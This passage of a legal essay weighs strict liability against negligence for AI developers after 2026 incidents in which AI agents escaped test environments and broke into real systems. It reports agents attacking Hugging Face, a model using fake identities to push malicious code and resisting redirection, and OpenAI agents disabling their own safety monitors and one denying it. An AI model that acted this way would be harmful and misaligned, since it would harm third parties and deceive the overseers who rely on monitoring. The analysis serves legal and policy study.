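Much of the evidence suggests that the incidents were preventable. Anthropic lists measures that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely: checking every route to the internet before the tests began, watching the logs live, reviewing transcripts more thoroughly, and telling Claude which systems were in scope. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough. It also had not told the agents to stay off the internet or to avoid deceiving people. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets.

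Some of the missing precautions also required almost no effort, such as a clearer statement of scope, which cut GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks from 12 percent of runs to 0.4 percent. Under Judge Hand's formula, a tester who leaves out such a statement is careless unless the expected harm is trivial. Clear instructions are not enough by themselves, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face violated theirs. But a developer can combine them with a closed network and live monitoring, and negligence law already covers a developer that fails to do so.

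Weil's answer, that the precautions were not obviously careless, is weak in OpenAI's case because of the June alert. It is stronger for AISI, which had no motive to cut corners. AISI says that open internet access and disabled classifiers had been common practice in such tests. Following other experts' practice is not a complete defense, but it gives a tester a respectable argument that it took reasonable care by the standards of the time.

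An article on the legal site Mondaq goes too far in treating AISI's incident as the cleanest case for strict liability because AISI had left the internet open on purpose, so nobody can blame a containment error. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear to have no legitimate solution. AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI accepts that its own choices partly enabled what happened.

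Even if nobody was careless in July, that alone would not justify a designation, because a designation governs future cases. By the autumn every developer knew about the July failures and had easy ways to prevent most of them, so reasonable care now requires more than it did then. Weil's argument is therefore strongest if each new generation of models fails in some way that careful people did not foresee, because fixing the last failure would then not remove the risk. AISI gave this some support when, commenting on its September test, it described spotting kinds of failure not seen in earlier models as an urgent and unsolved problem.

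This is why incidents after developers tighten their controls are more informative than the July breach. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that, during internal coding jobs in October, one OpenAI agent switched off safety alerts and another removed its own monitor and denied it. OpenAI relies on monitoring as one of its main precautions, so these cases make it harder to argue that care has solved the problem. However, neither agent is known to have entered anyone else's system, and if an agent could remove its own monitor, OpenAI may simply have designed the monitor badly.

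Anthropic's later study of AISI's incident suggests that correcting a model partway through may not work. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it very hard to turn Mythos 5 away from its attack, even after telling it that it was dealing with real people. With such a model, a precaution that depends on a supervisor stepping in would do little good unless the supervisor could cut the model off. Anthropic says that its newer models are less likely to take such destructive actions.

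### The victim's own security

Section 20 counts only the risk that remains when "all actors," including victims, take reasonable care. Anthropic's models got into real companies through weak passwords, pages that required no login, and SQL injection, an old technique for sending commands to a database through a website's input. Ordinary care would have closed most of these openings. A developer could therefore argue that such intrusions do not count toward the remaining risk. The same argument could succeed in a state that follows section 520, because Judge Posner also considered the care of everyone who handled the tank car.

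How much risk remains depends largely on how careful a business has to be. The NCSC advises organizations to fix known flaws within hours, and to disconnect or replace internet-facing systems that they cannot patch or monitor. If reasonable care meant all of that, a court would have to ignore much of the danger that exists today, because Haigh based his warning on the security practices that the agency commonly encounters. A small company can probably act reasonably without doing everything a national security agency advises. On that view, some break-ins at imperfectly protected companies would still count as risk that remains after reasonable care.

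AISI's incident shows how much can depend on other people's care. A volunteer maintainer of an open-source project rejected malicious code that Mythos 5 submitted, even though the model used fake identities to press for approval. Another member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. Both took the care assumed under section 20, and the attack failed. But AISI considers the margin narrow in several cases because it depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

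The best response to a developer who blames the victim is that some attacks exploit previously unknown flaws. A business cannot install a repair that does not exist, and strong passwords do not help if an attacker can bypass the login. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox through such flaws, and GPT-6 Astra has found more of them in widely used software. Zero Energy also suggests that reasonable security may not be enough, since its network may have been more secure than those of many real companies. A security team might still have noticed and stopped the attack. Hugging Face's monitoring caught the July intruders, but only after they had copied private data.

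The "all actors" wording therefore helps developers most when their models succeed through basic techniques, as Anthropic's did. It will help them less as models become able to succeed against careful victims.

### What record would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a record of intrusions that occurred while developers were following a documented standard of care. Someone would have to write the standard before the tests, so that nobody could define reasonable care afterward as whatever would have prevented the accident. The standard would cover network isolation, live monitoring, clear instructions, a check that the task can be solved, and authority to stop a run. Outside inspectors would confirm that the developer had followed it. The record would also need the total number of runs, since the rate of intrusions can't be calculated without it.

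A developer could run enough tests to show that the intrusion rate has fallen. If it records no intrusions in n independent runs, it can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Around 70,500 clean runs would show that the rate had fallen below the one in Anthropic's review, and a million would put it below 3 in a million. The runs would have to include hard tasks with the newest models, where intrusions are most likely. Anthropic took seven months to find its January incident, so someone would also have to search the transcripts thoroughly.

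Investigators should record the cause of each intrusion and the damage it does. If most intrusions followed a skipped check or an ignored alert, negligence liability would address the main cause. The case for strict liability would be much stronger if inspectors found that serious intrusions continued through previously unknown flaws even though developers had followed the standard and victims had kept up their passwords and patches. A few harmless intrusions would not be enough, since no activity is perfectly safe.

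No such record could have existed in July, because developers had not agreed on a standard. Escape was a known danger, since AISI had introduced a test in March of whether agents can escape their sandboxes. But AISI did not publish its view of the technical practices that developers most urgently need until October 12, 2026. Until inspectors can measure developers against practices like these, a plaintiff will have to prove residual risk mainly from incidents in which somebody made an avoidable mistake.

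## Which activity is judged, how common it is and what it is worth

Before a judge could rule on OpenAI's July tests, the two sides would argue about what to call them. OpenAI could accurately call them AI development, which many companies do and much of the public benefits from. The plaintiff could just as accurately call them hacking tests with several safeguards switched off, which very few organizations run and which sound risky.

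A developer will want the activity described as broadly as possible. Most software development harms nobody, so a plaintiff who had to show that software development as a whole is highly risky would lose at once.

A plaintiff will want to describe the activity narrowly, but the description can be too narrow. Suppose Hugging Face defined the activity as running hacking agents next to a package server that gives them a route to the internet. That describes a mistake, and reasonable care would remove most of the danger, so the claim would fail on factor (c) of section 520 and belong in negligence. Blasting works as a category because it covers careful blasting as well as careless blasting, and a category for AI would have to do the same.

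Two fireworks cases show how much the description of the activity can matter. In *Klein v. Pyrodyne Corp* (1991), a mortar tube tipped over at a Fourth of July show, and a shell flew 500 feet sideways and exploded near the crowd, burning Danny Klein's face and seriously injuring his eyes. The Washington Supreme Court considered the danger of firing explosive shells near large crowds and held the fireworks company strictly liable. In *Toms v. Calvary Assembly of God, Inc*, a dairy farmer sued a church and others over a display. The Maryland Court of Appeals, in an opinion reprinted in CALI's *Distinguishing Strict Liability from Negligence (Socratic Script)*, a chapter of an online law casebook, framed the issue as whether the noise of fireworks was abnormally dangerous. It held that lawful displays are not abnormally dangerous because Maryland's regulations significantly reduce the risk.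 A court can much more easily call a loud noise near a farm ordinary than a shell exploding beside a crowd.

The Washington court took strict licensing rules as evidence that fireworks are dangerous, while the Maryland court took similar rules as evidence that the danger was under control. AI developers would struggle to use the Maryland reasoning, since Ramakrishnan describes the regulation of their models before release as "anemic".

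### Who trains, tests and releases these models

The company in *Klein* argued that fireworks are a common way to celebrate the Fourth of July. The court answered that many people enjoy fireworks but few put on displays, and that state law barred anyone without a license from doing so. Under the Second Restatement's commentary, which the court followed, whether an activity is common depends on how many people carry it on themselves. The commentary's examples of uncommon activities include driving a tank and drilling for oil.

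Counted this way, the things that developers do with a frontier model come out differently:

| Activity | Who carries it on | Who else uses the model | Common usage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | A handful of companies | Nobody yet | No |
| Testing its hacking ability with safeguards reduced | Developers, government institutes and a few specialist firms | Nobody outside the test | No |
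| Restricted release to vetted defenders | A few developers | Selected companies and researchers | Probably not |
| General release | A few developers | Hundreds of millions of people | Disputed |
| Open-weights release | A few developers publish the model | Anyone who downloads it | Probably not for publishing; increasingly likely for running |

Weil considers training and deploying frontier models "clearly not activities of common usage, at least with current technology", because they require enormous computing resources. He is right about training. Training can also cause harm before any release, since OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in May during training runs. A designation limited to released models would not cover that harm.

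Ramakrishnan thinks that more developers, including some outside the United States, will soon be able to build models with highly dangerous capabilities, which will make it harder to call this activity uncommon. He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who predicted in April 2026 that open models from China would match the hacking ability of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half.

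AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, suggests that offensive cyber capability is spreading quickly. AISI gave two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 short hacking tasks and five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older. On a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. Overall, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

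AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. It also warns that the gap may not hold for the unusually large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. If it did hold, open-weight models would match them between August and November, about a year earlier than Clark's outer limit.

These figures measure how fast a capability spreads, not how many people carry on an activity. Even if fifty companies trained models at this level, training would still be much rarer than blasting. Weil's point about computing costs fails, however, when the activity is running the models. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An activity that costs about a dollar could become common very quickly, so a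 plaintiff would have to define the defendant's activity more narrowly, such as setting a model to break into other people's computers.

Some courts define "common" more loosely than the court in *Klein* did. Shavell's *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018) gives hunting and construction as examples of dangerous activities that escape strict liability because they are common, though most people do neither. A judge who used the word that loosely might decide that AI development is already common.

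### Electricity, gasoline and AI

Developers have a better argument in the Third Restatement's commentary, which says that an activity can be in common usage even if only one company carries it out. Its example is a company that sends electricity through wires, or gas through mains, to most of the buildings in a town. This counts as common usage because the wires and pipes are everywhere and most people are connected to them.

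The Washington Court of Appeals (1981) refused to impose strict liability for overhead power lines, noting that such lines are everywhere in rural communities and that the value of electricity needs no explanation. Washington's highest court took the same view of underground gas pipes in *New Meadows*. But in *Siegler* it had earlier imposed strict liability for hauling gasoline in bulk by road, although almost every household uses gasoline. Widespread use of a product therefore does not make every step in supplying it common.

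General release is the AI activity closest to the electric wires, because customers connect directly to the model and many victims of an intrusion will also be customers. An internal hacking test is more like the gasoline truck, because it is a step in supplying the product that customers never take part in. The research model behind most of the July agents had no customers. GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case because the public was already using it, but the version that attacked Hugging Face had several of the public version's safeguards turned off.

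### How flying became ordinary

Ground damage from aircraft was once a standard example of strict liability. The idea goes back to *Guille v. Swan*, in which a balloonist's descent in 1822 did about $15 of damage and the crowd that followed him brought the total to $90 (Open Casebook's *Strict Liability*). A century later, the commission that drafts model state laws proposed a Uniform Aeronautics Act that made owners strictly liable for all ground damage, and twenty-three states adopted it. The first Restatement took the same approach in 1938, on the basis that nobody could completely control even the best-built aeroplane.

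The rule then lost support. The commission withdrew its model law as obsolete in 1943, and by 1987 only six states still held owners strictly liable. The Second Restatement nevertheless kept a special rule for aircraft, section 520A, which makes both the operator and the owner liable for ground damage no matter how careful they were.

In *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft Company* (1987), the Washington Supreme Court refused to adopt that rule and held that Douglas Crosby would have to prove negligence. A plane had run out of fuel and come down on the roof of his garage in Seattle, doing $3,199.89 of damage. The court found no case that had relied on section 520A. It reasoned that flying was now safer than driving, that federal regulation and better technology had reduced the danger, and that aviation was now in common usage and an integral part of modern society.

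Crosby also asked for a separate rule for test flights. The plane had a newly converted engine, and its owner was still waiting for federal certification of the fuel system. The test was whether reasonable care could remove the high risk, regardless of whether test flights were more dangerous than ordinary ones. The court declined to create a separate rule because it thought reasonable care could do so, given the extensive federal regulations on designing and testing aircraft.

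An AI developer would cite this part of *Crosby*, since a hacking test of a new model resembles a test flight. A plaintiff could answer that the court's main reason does not apply, because no federal agency certifies frontier models or sets detailed rules for testing them.

Justice Brachtenbach's dissent offers a way to separate ordinary AI use from the July tests. He relied on the scholar Vold, who argued that a negligence standard is fair where people share both the risks and the benefits of an activity, as drivers do on a highway. A homeowner under a falling plane shares only the risk. Hugging Face shares in the benefits of AI generally, since it uses AI models and used one to investigate the attack, but it was not running hacking agents that might have broken into OpenAI.

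Flying became safer as it became common, so the judges in *Crosby* did not have to decide how to treat a common activity that was still very dangerous. AI could present that problem, because the number of users has grown much faster than anyone's ability to show that the models stay within bounds. Under section 520, a judge could give the continuing danger more weight than the growth in use. Section 20 does not allow this, because common usage rules out strict liability however dangerous the activity is.

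### An inappropriate place on the internet

Factor (e) of section 520 is easy to apply to physical activities because a judge can look at who is nearby. The fairground in *Klein* was a suitable place for fireworks because the organizers could seat the audience at a reasonable distance. Distance protects nobody online, so the address of OpenAI's data center has no bearing on who might be hurt. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) reviews 48 propositions about conflict in cyberspace, including that attackers are in "immediate intercontinental proximity" to a nation's sources of power.

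For an AI model, the nearest equivalent of a physical location is the network on which it runs. Running a model with open internet access is like blasting on a city street, while using a test network with no route to the outside is like blasting in an empty desert. On this reading, AISI chose an inappropriate place for its July tests, because it deliberately left internet access open. OpenAI thought it had chosen a closed network. But isolating a network is also a precaution, which the judge will already have considered under factor (c), so considering it here would count the same fact twice.

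Permission may be a better test of whether the place is appropriate. A company that runs a model on its own servers, or on those of a consenting client, is working where it has a right to be. Under that test, restricted release to defenders would look appropriate as long as they stay on their own systems. Factor (e) would also have a separate role, since an agent can be in a well-monitored environment and still have no right to touch the machine it is probing.

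Appropriateness of place will seldom decide a case. In *Klein*, the fireworks company lost even though the fairground was an appropriate place. A court that follows section 20 does not consider place separately.

### Value to defenders

Factor (f) compares an activity's dangers with its value to the community, and the result again depends on how the activity is described. The value of developing frontier AI includes medical advice, programming and everything else customers do with the models, while the value of testing a model's ability to hack is mainly what the test teaches developers and defenders.

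Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 to secure critical software, is the best-known example of the defensive value of AI systems with offensive cyber capability. Ramakrishnan quotes the company's claim that one of its models had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities", including some in every major operating system and web browser. He also says Anthropic first gave a powerful model only to certain parties, including organizations responsible for critical infrastructure. OpenAI has a similar scheme, where individual users can verify their identity, companies can apply for their whole team, and some researchers can ask to join an invitation-only program.

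If the figure is right, the benefit could be very large, because a repaired flaw protects everyone who uses the software. However, Anthropic was counting its own model's discoveries, and finding a flaw doesn't repair it. A court would want to know how many of the flaws the software's makers had fixed, and how many of them attackers would otherwise have found. The evidence also concerns restricted release, so it helps a developer that gives a model to vetted defenders but is weak evidence about the effects of giving the same model to everyone.

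The value of restricted release depends partly on timing. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare before attackers get similar tools without the same safeguards. A gap of four to seven months is short for a hospital or water company that has to test each patch before installing it. A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so it could not undo a mistake about whether defenders were ready.

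Publishing a model's weights has its own value because it lets independent researchers inspect the model and companies run it without sending private data to the developer. Ramakrishnan also quotes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the American government's civilian cyber defense agency, which reported in 2024 a general consensus among security experts that open-source security tools do more good for defenders than harm. That consensus supports open release, but it is weaker evidence about a model that can carry out much of an attack by itself, because it concerned tools that a skilled person operates.

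It is unclear whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do, then considered how AI might change each one. For example, attackers need to succeed only once and can choose when and whom to strike, while defenders design the networks, can monitor them and can prepare to recover. He expects AI to strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, and concludes that no single answer applies to all of cyberspace. His assessments, which he calls preliminary, were written a year before the jump in hacking ability that AISI measured in April 2026.

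The benefits may also be uneven. Lohn notes that small organizations cannot afford large security teams or the most talented defenders. A model that helps a large bank more than it helps the bank's attackers could still help a small clinic's attackers more than it helps the clinic. Factor (f) requires a judge to add these effects together, but nobody has yet measured them well enough.

A plaintiff probably couldn't prove on this evidence that the dangers of hacking tests, or of restricted release, outweigh their value, but may not need to. In *Klein*, the court accepted that the tradition of Fourth of July fireworks outweighed their risks, but still imposed strict liability because the first four factors were met. A developer that wants to avoid strict liability for its tests would therefore do better to show that care removes the risk than that the tests are useful.

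### Where to draw the line between capabilities

Strict liability could be limited to models with abnormally dangerous capabilities, which would avoid designating all of AI as abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan objects that the threshold for such capabilities is unclear. He assumes for the sake of argument that a model has an abnormally dangerous capability if it can carry out a long attack on critical infrastructure by itself, killing thousands of people or doing billions of dollars of damage. He then asks whether the same is true of a model that can find weaknesses in sophisticated code, or of one that can find them in simple code.

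In his view, the only real difference between these models is how much harm each is likely to cause, and therefore how much caution and justification its release requires. Courts already consider those questions in negligence cases. He concludes that a judge who classified capabilities would be making the same judgment less openly.

Developers have already published thresholds of this kind. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the levels of hacking ability at which companies say a model needs extra safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is "High" if it can automate a whole attack on "reasonably hardened targets", or automate both the discovery and the exploitation of weaknesses that matter in practice. A model is "Critical", the level OpenAI assigned to GPT-6 Astra, if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on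 hardened targets when given only a general goal.

These definitions answer part of Ramakrishnan's question. His autonomous attacker would rate at least High and probably Critical. A model that finds flaws only in simple code would usually fall below both levels. The level of the model in between would depend on whether it could also exploit the flaws it found. That is a reasonable place to draw a line because a flaw harms nobody until somebody exploits it. But a court would still have to decide what "reasonably hardened" means, which requires the kind of judgment Ramakrishnan says nobody can avoid.

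The companies also measure different things. OpenAI's levels describe what a model can do, largely by itself. Amazon and Microsoft consider how much a model would help a person with limited skill, and Meta starts from harmful outcomes such as large-scale fraud. When Jackson and colleagues wrote, xAI had no cyber threshold and relied on a basic policy of refusing harmful requests, and Nvidia had acknowledged the risk without setting a threshold. Jackson and colleagues criticize the existing thresholds as fragmented and weakly connected to evidence, and they want quantitative ones that account for who might attack and how much damage would follow. If courts held each company to its own threshold, a developer without one would be in the best position.

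The 2026 intrusions show a further problem with any threshold based on capability. A model of modest ability can seriously harm a poorly protected victim if it disregards the limits of its task, and the published thresholds do not measure that tendency. Anthropic's research model used basic methods to compromise a company. The models that attacked Hugging Face were older than GPT-6 Astra, so a rule that began at the Critical threshold might not have covered them.

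A court could instead draw the line according to what the developer did. A company's own records will usually show whether it set a model to break into computers and whether it switched off safeguards first. A category defined this way would cover all four intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July and would exclude ordinary chatbots. It would not cover a released model that attacks someone while doing ordinary work. For released models, a court would still have to grade capabilities, and Ramakrishnan's objection remains strong.

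Judges have drawn such lines even when they found it difficult. In *Schuck v. Beck*, a 2021 case about a chlorine tank, the Washington Court of Appeals imposed strict liability, though it admitted the classification was hard. It also ruled on the plaintiff's other claims in case the state's highest court disagreed about strict liability.

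## Whether data loss and financial loss count as harm

Even if a court classed hacking tests as abnormally dangerous, strict liability would cover only some of the losses they cause. Section 519 of the Second Restatement covers harm to people, land and chattels (movable property). The Third Restatement covers physical harm, meaning physical impairment of the human body, land or tangible belongings. Most computer intrusions cause no such impairment. An intruder typically copies files, and the victim then pays people to investigate, rebuild machines and replace passwords.

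Porcaro wants the law to treat advanced AI as ultrahazardous, but he concedes that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of injury or property damage rather than financial loss or data theft. He thinks they might extend the doctrine, especially where an attack on computers also does physical harm.

Whether data loss and financial loss count as harm may decide most cases. None of the intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July is known to have caused injury or physical damage. A developer sued over any of them could therefore accept, for the sake of argument, that its tests were abnormally dangerous and still ask the judge to dismiss the claim.

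### Why courts refuse purely financial losses

Negligence law has a similar limit, the economic loss rule, under which a claim usually fails if the plaintiff's only loss is financial. The rule does not bar claims for financial losses that follow from physical damage, so the owner of a burned factory can claim for lost profits as well as for the building.

Justice Cuéllar set out the reasons for the rule in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). In October 2015, an underground gas storage facility near Los Angeles began a leak that lasted four months and forced about 15,000 people to move out. Local businesses lost customers and sued the gas company for the lost income, but none claimed injury or property damage. The California Supreme Court unanimously held that the company owed them no duty in negligence to prevent purely financial loss.

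The main reason for denying recovery for purely financial losses is that they spread well beyond the people whose property is damaged. Cuéllar borrowed another judge's example of an oil spill, which harms the people whose property the oil reaches, but also blockaded ships, marina merchants, their employees, their suppliers and the suppliers' suppliers. The businesses suing over the gas leak had proposed limiting recovery to those within five miles of it. Cuéllar saw no good reason to pay a shop 4.9 miles away and refuse one 5.1 miles away.

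Other limits would have encouraged bad behavior. If only businesses that closed could claim, a restaurant would have a reason to shut instead of serving its few remaining customers. If the company had to pay everyone inside an evacuation zone, it would have a reason to keep the zone small, perhaps by telling officials less about the danger. Cuéllar also cited a federal court's reasoning in a chemical spill case that a business knows its own likely losses and can insure against them. An insurer cannot easily set a premium for a company that might owe money to a whole region.

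Cuéllar called this the "least-worst rule". He admitted that it lets people with slight injuries sue while shutting out people with devastating financial losses.

Some cyberattacks would raise the same line-drawing problem. If an agent disabled a large cloud provider, thousands of shops could lose a day's sales, and their suppliers could lose orders. Hugging Face's position is different because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's own systems. A court could identify it as a victim without drawing a line on a map, and it can produce bills for the clean-up. Cuéllar expressly took no view on whether the line-drawing problems persist in cyberspace, so a court could decide that the reasons for the rule are weak where the plaintiff was the direct target.

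That would help Hugging Face in negligence, but the Restatements' requirement of physical harm would still be an obstacle to strict liability. The businesses near the gas leak had also pleaded strict liability for ultrahazardous activity, according to a summary of the California Court of Appeal's *S. Cal. Gas Co. v. Superior Court of L. A. Cnty* (2017), but the state's highest court ruled only on negligence. A judge has some reason to be more cautious about financial loss under strict liability. Negligence plaintiffs must prove carelessness, which excludes some claims. Without that requirement, restricting the kinds of loss that count becomes more important for limiting claims.

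### When an intrusion damages a computer

A plaintiff could try to avoid both obstacles by arguing that the intrusion damaged a computer, which is movable property. The leading case on interference with computers is the Supreme Court of California's *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six emails criticizing the company, each to thousands of its employees. Intel sued him for trespass to chattels, a tort that protects movable property from interference.

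The court held that an electronic message is not a trespass to chattels unless it damages the computer system or impairs its functioning. Intel's staff had spent time trying to block the emails, but the court refused to count that as an injury to the computers, reasoning that time spent preventing damage cannot, without circularity, be used to prove it. The court distinguished earlier rulings against bulk emailers because their messages had filled up providers' storage and slowed their machines.

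Hugging Face has a better argument for harm than Intel had. Hamidi didn't breach any security and used Intel's email system for its intended purpose. OpenAI's agents ran commands on servers that Hugging Face then had to rebuild before it could trust them again. Hugging Face could argue that a server it can't trust is impaired even if it still runs.

A later California Court of Appeal decision, *Casillas v. Berkshire Hathaway Homestate Insurance Company* (2022), makes this argument harder in that state. Two people alleged that investigators working for insurers had hacked a legal services company almost daily for 15 months and copied about 33,000 litigation files, including the plaintiffs' own. The court rejected their claim for trespass to chattels because the copying had not disrupted the system, altered the files or kept the plaintiffs from using them. It left open whether they could have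 sued for invasion of privacy or under California's computer crime statute.

Hugging Face could also distinguish *Casillas*, because the plaintiffs there did not own the system and conceded that the hackers had not damaged it. Oddly, though, under both decisions an agent that floods a server with requests has probably injured the owner's property, while an agent that quietly copies every password on the server may not have.

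Neither case was about abnormally dangerous activities, so neither settles what counts as physical harm under the Restatements. But they suggest that a California judge would want evidence that the machine stopped working properly.

### Whether data is property

An agent that wipes data causes something closer to ordinary damage than one that copies it, because the owner loses the data. Courts disagree about whether such a loss counts as property damage, and many of their decisions concern insurance policies.

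Customers sued America Online (AOL), alleging that new software it released in 1999 altered their other programs, lost their stored data and crashed their computers. AOL asked its insurer to defend it under a policy covering "physical damage to tangible property". In *America Online, Incorporated v. St. Paul Mercury Insurance Company* (2003), Judge Niemeyer ruled for the insurer. He reasoned that scratching a hard drive would physically damage it, but scrambling the data on it would not. He compared the data to the combination of a lock. Forgetting the combination makes the lock useless but does not physically damage it.

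Judge Traxler dissented, comparing the hard drive to a car door. A dent only rearranges the door's metal, and a repairer can push it back, but most people would agree that the car is damaged. He thought that a change to a hard drive that stops the computer from working likewise damages the computer.

Traxler's comparison is better for a server that will not start. It also avoids the question of whether data is property, because the machine itself is damaged. Niemeyer's comparison is more persuasive when the machine still works and only the information is lost.

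Niemeyer was interpreting a contract under Virginia law, and small differences in wording can matter. About six months earlier, the same federal appeals court had decided that a company's own property policy covered data lost when a former employee hacked the company, as Johnston (2003) reports in *Hacker Attack*. Such policies typically cover "physical loss or damage to property", without the word "tangible", according to Robins Kaplan's *Physical but Not Tangible Electronic Data Losses*. The Third Restatement's definition includes "tangible", which helps a developer.

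Minnesota courts have distinguished the loss of data from its misappropriation, a distinction that would be useful in tort. Adams (2003), writing for a law firm, describes one case in which the permanent loss of a computer tape and its data was property damage. In a later case, the court found that the misappropriation of confidential information kept in binders was not property damage, because the information had not been damaged or destroyed.

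### Negligence claims over stolen data

Victims of data theft have had more success with negligence claims. In Pennsylvania, thieves took the personal and financial information of all 62,000 current and former employees of UPMC, a medical center, and used it to file fraudulent tax returns. The employees sued UPMC for careless security. The trial judge dismissed the claim because the losses were purely financial and because he feared that allowing it could lead to hundreds of thousands of lawsuits.

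In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania revived the claim and held that an employer must take reasonable care of sensitive employee information that it keeps on an internet-connected computer system. It also held that the thieves' crime did not excuse UPMC, and that a plaintiff can recover purely financial losses in negligence if the defendant breached a duty that exists independently of any contract. Hunton Privacy Blog's *Supreme Court of Pennsylvania Ruling on Common Law Duty* (2018) explains that the court saw the employer's duty as an existing one applied to new facts, because UPMC's own alleged conduct had created the risk.

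Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI created the risk more directly than UPMC did, because OpenAI's own agents carried out the break-in. This gives Hugging Face a somewhat better chance of recovering its clean-up costs in Pennsylvania than Ramakrishnan suggests, since Ramakrishnan sees no existing remedy for such costs. But UPMC required employees to hand over their information as a condition of employment, and OpenAI had no comparable relationship with Hugging Face. A separate opinion in *Dittman v. UPMC* put more weight on that relationship and called the economic loss rule a bulwark against uncontrolled liability.

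*Dittman* also leaves the plaintiff to prove carelessness. A court could follow it in every respect and still limit strict liability to physical harm.

### Four losses under the present rules

The table assumes that a court has already classed the developer's activity as abnormally dangerous and that the victim can prove the developer's agent caused the loss.

| Loss | Does strict liability cover it today? | What would have to change |
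|---|---|---|
| Copied credentials and the clean-up | Probably not | The law would have to count unauthorized access, or the cost of responding to it, as harm |
| Wiped servers | Unsettled | A court would have to hold that a computer is damaged when it loses its data or stops working |
| Hospital outage that injures a patient | Yes for the patient, no for the hospital's lost income | Nothing for the patient; the hospital would need an exception for financial loss |
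| Damaged industrial equipment | Yes, including production lost during repairs | Nothing for the owner |

Copied credentials are the hardest loss to fit into the doctrine, because a stolen password still works for its owner. A sympathetic judge might treat a compromised server as damaged and award the cost of rebuilding it, but that reasoning would not cover the cost of replacing passwords on machines that no agent had accessed.

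How much a company can recover for a wiped server may depend on how the judge describes the damage. Suppose an agent erases a company's server, and the company spends $200,000 restoring its records and loses $500,000 in sales while it is offline. The company can claim both sums as consequences of property damage if the judge finds that the agent damaged the server, but it may recover nothing if the judge finds that the agent damaged only data and that data is not property.

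A patient's injury is the kind of harm that tort law has always covered, but she would still have to prove causation. If the outage sent her ambulance to a hospital twenty minutes farther away, the developer would argue that her illness would have done the same damage anyway. Her injury would also have to be the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous, a requirement the mink farmer's loss did not meet. A ruling that hacking tests are dangerous because they can shut down hospitals would help her meet it. Section 522 of the Second Restatement would still leave the developer liable to her even if the hospital had carelessly failed to keep a backup.

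When an AI agent interferes with industrial equipment, the owner's claim can depend on when the owner notices. Suppose an agent changes the settings on a factory's pump, and the pump overheats and cracks. The owner can claim for the pump and for the production lost while it is out of use. If the owner notices the agent before anything breaks and stops the factory for two days as a precaution, it may lose just as much money and have no claim in strict liability. In both cases, customers waiting for the factory's goods are in the same position as the shops near the gas leak.

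### Whether a mostly financial risk is enough

The kind of harm also matters earlier, when the judge decides whether the activity is abnormally dangerous. Section 20 of the Third Restatement requires a highly significant risk of physical harm, so financial losses do not count toward it, however large. Section 520 of the Second Restatement gives a judge more room to weigh the factors, but it too concerns harm to people, land and chattels.

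Occasional physical consequences are therefore enough only if they pose a serious risk by themselves. If a developer did a million test runs a year, had break-ins at Anthropic's rate of about 43 per million runs, and one break-in in a thousand hurt a person, it would injure someone about every 23 years. A judge would probably not call that risk highly significant unless a single accident could hurt a great many people.

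The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and nobody yet knows the real proportion. A rare accident can still be a serious risk if it would be catastrophic, so evidence that models can get into hospital networks and industrial controls would help a plaintiff more than a long list of data thefts.

Even if that evidence persuaded a judge, it would not help a company whose data an agent had only copied. The activity would be abnormally dangerous because it might injure people, and the company's loss would be of a different kind.

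### How far to extend the rule

The narrowest extension would treat the destruction of data, or of a computer's ability to work, as property damage. This is easy to defend because the owner has lost something it had, and the cost of restoring it is usually measurable. It would not allow claims by distant businesses that lost sales. A judge could adopt it by following Traxler's reasoning about the dented car. But it would have done little for the victims of the July intrusions, because the agents mostly copied data.

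A wider extension would let a computer's operator recover the cost of investigating and cleaning up after an unauthorized entry, even if the intruder destroyed nothing. Hugging Face could then claim for its clean-up, and so could the owners of the 15 systems that ran Claude's malicious package. The extension would not cover people who merely found Hugging Face's site unavailable.

A harder case is a company whose credentials the agents copied from somebody else's server. No agent entered the company's machines, but it still has to spend money replacing the credentials. If it can recover that money, a user who changes a password after reading about the breach may also ask for compensation. The court would again have to set an arbitrary cutoff, as it would between the shops 4.9 and 5.1 miles away.

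A legislature can set such a limit more easily, as Cuéllar pointed out. California already lets people recover lost profits after an oil spill without proving fault, but only if they earn at least 25 percent of their income from activities that use natural resources, a threshold a judge could hardly have derived from precedent. For AI, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, lists "catastrophic disruption" beside death and serious injury in its findings. Findings explain a law's purpose, so a legislature that wanted to cover disruption without physical damage would do better to put it in the definition of harm.

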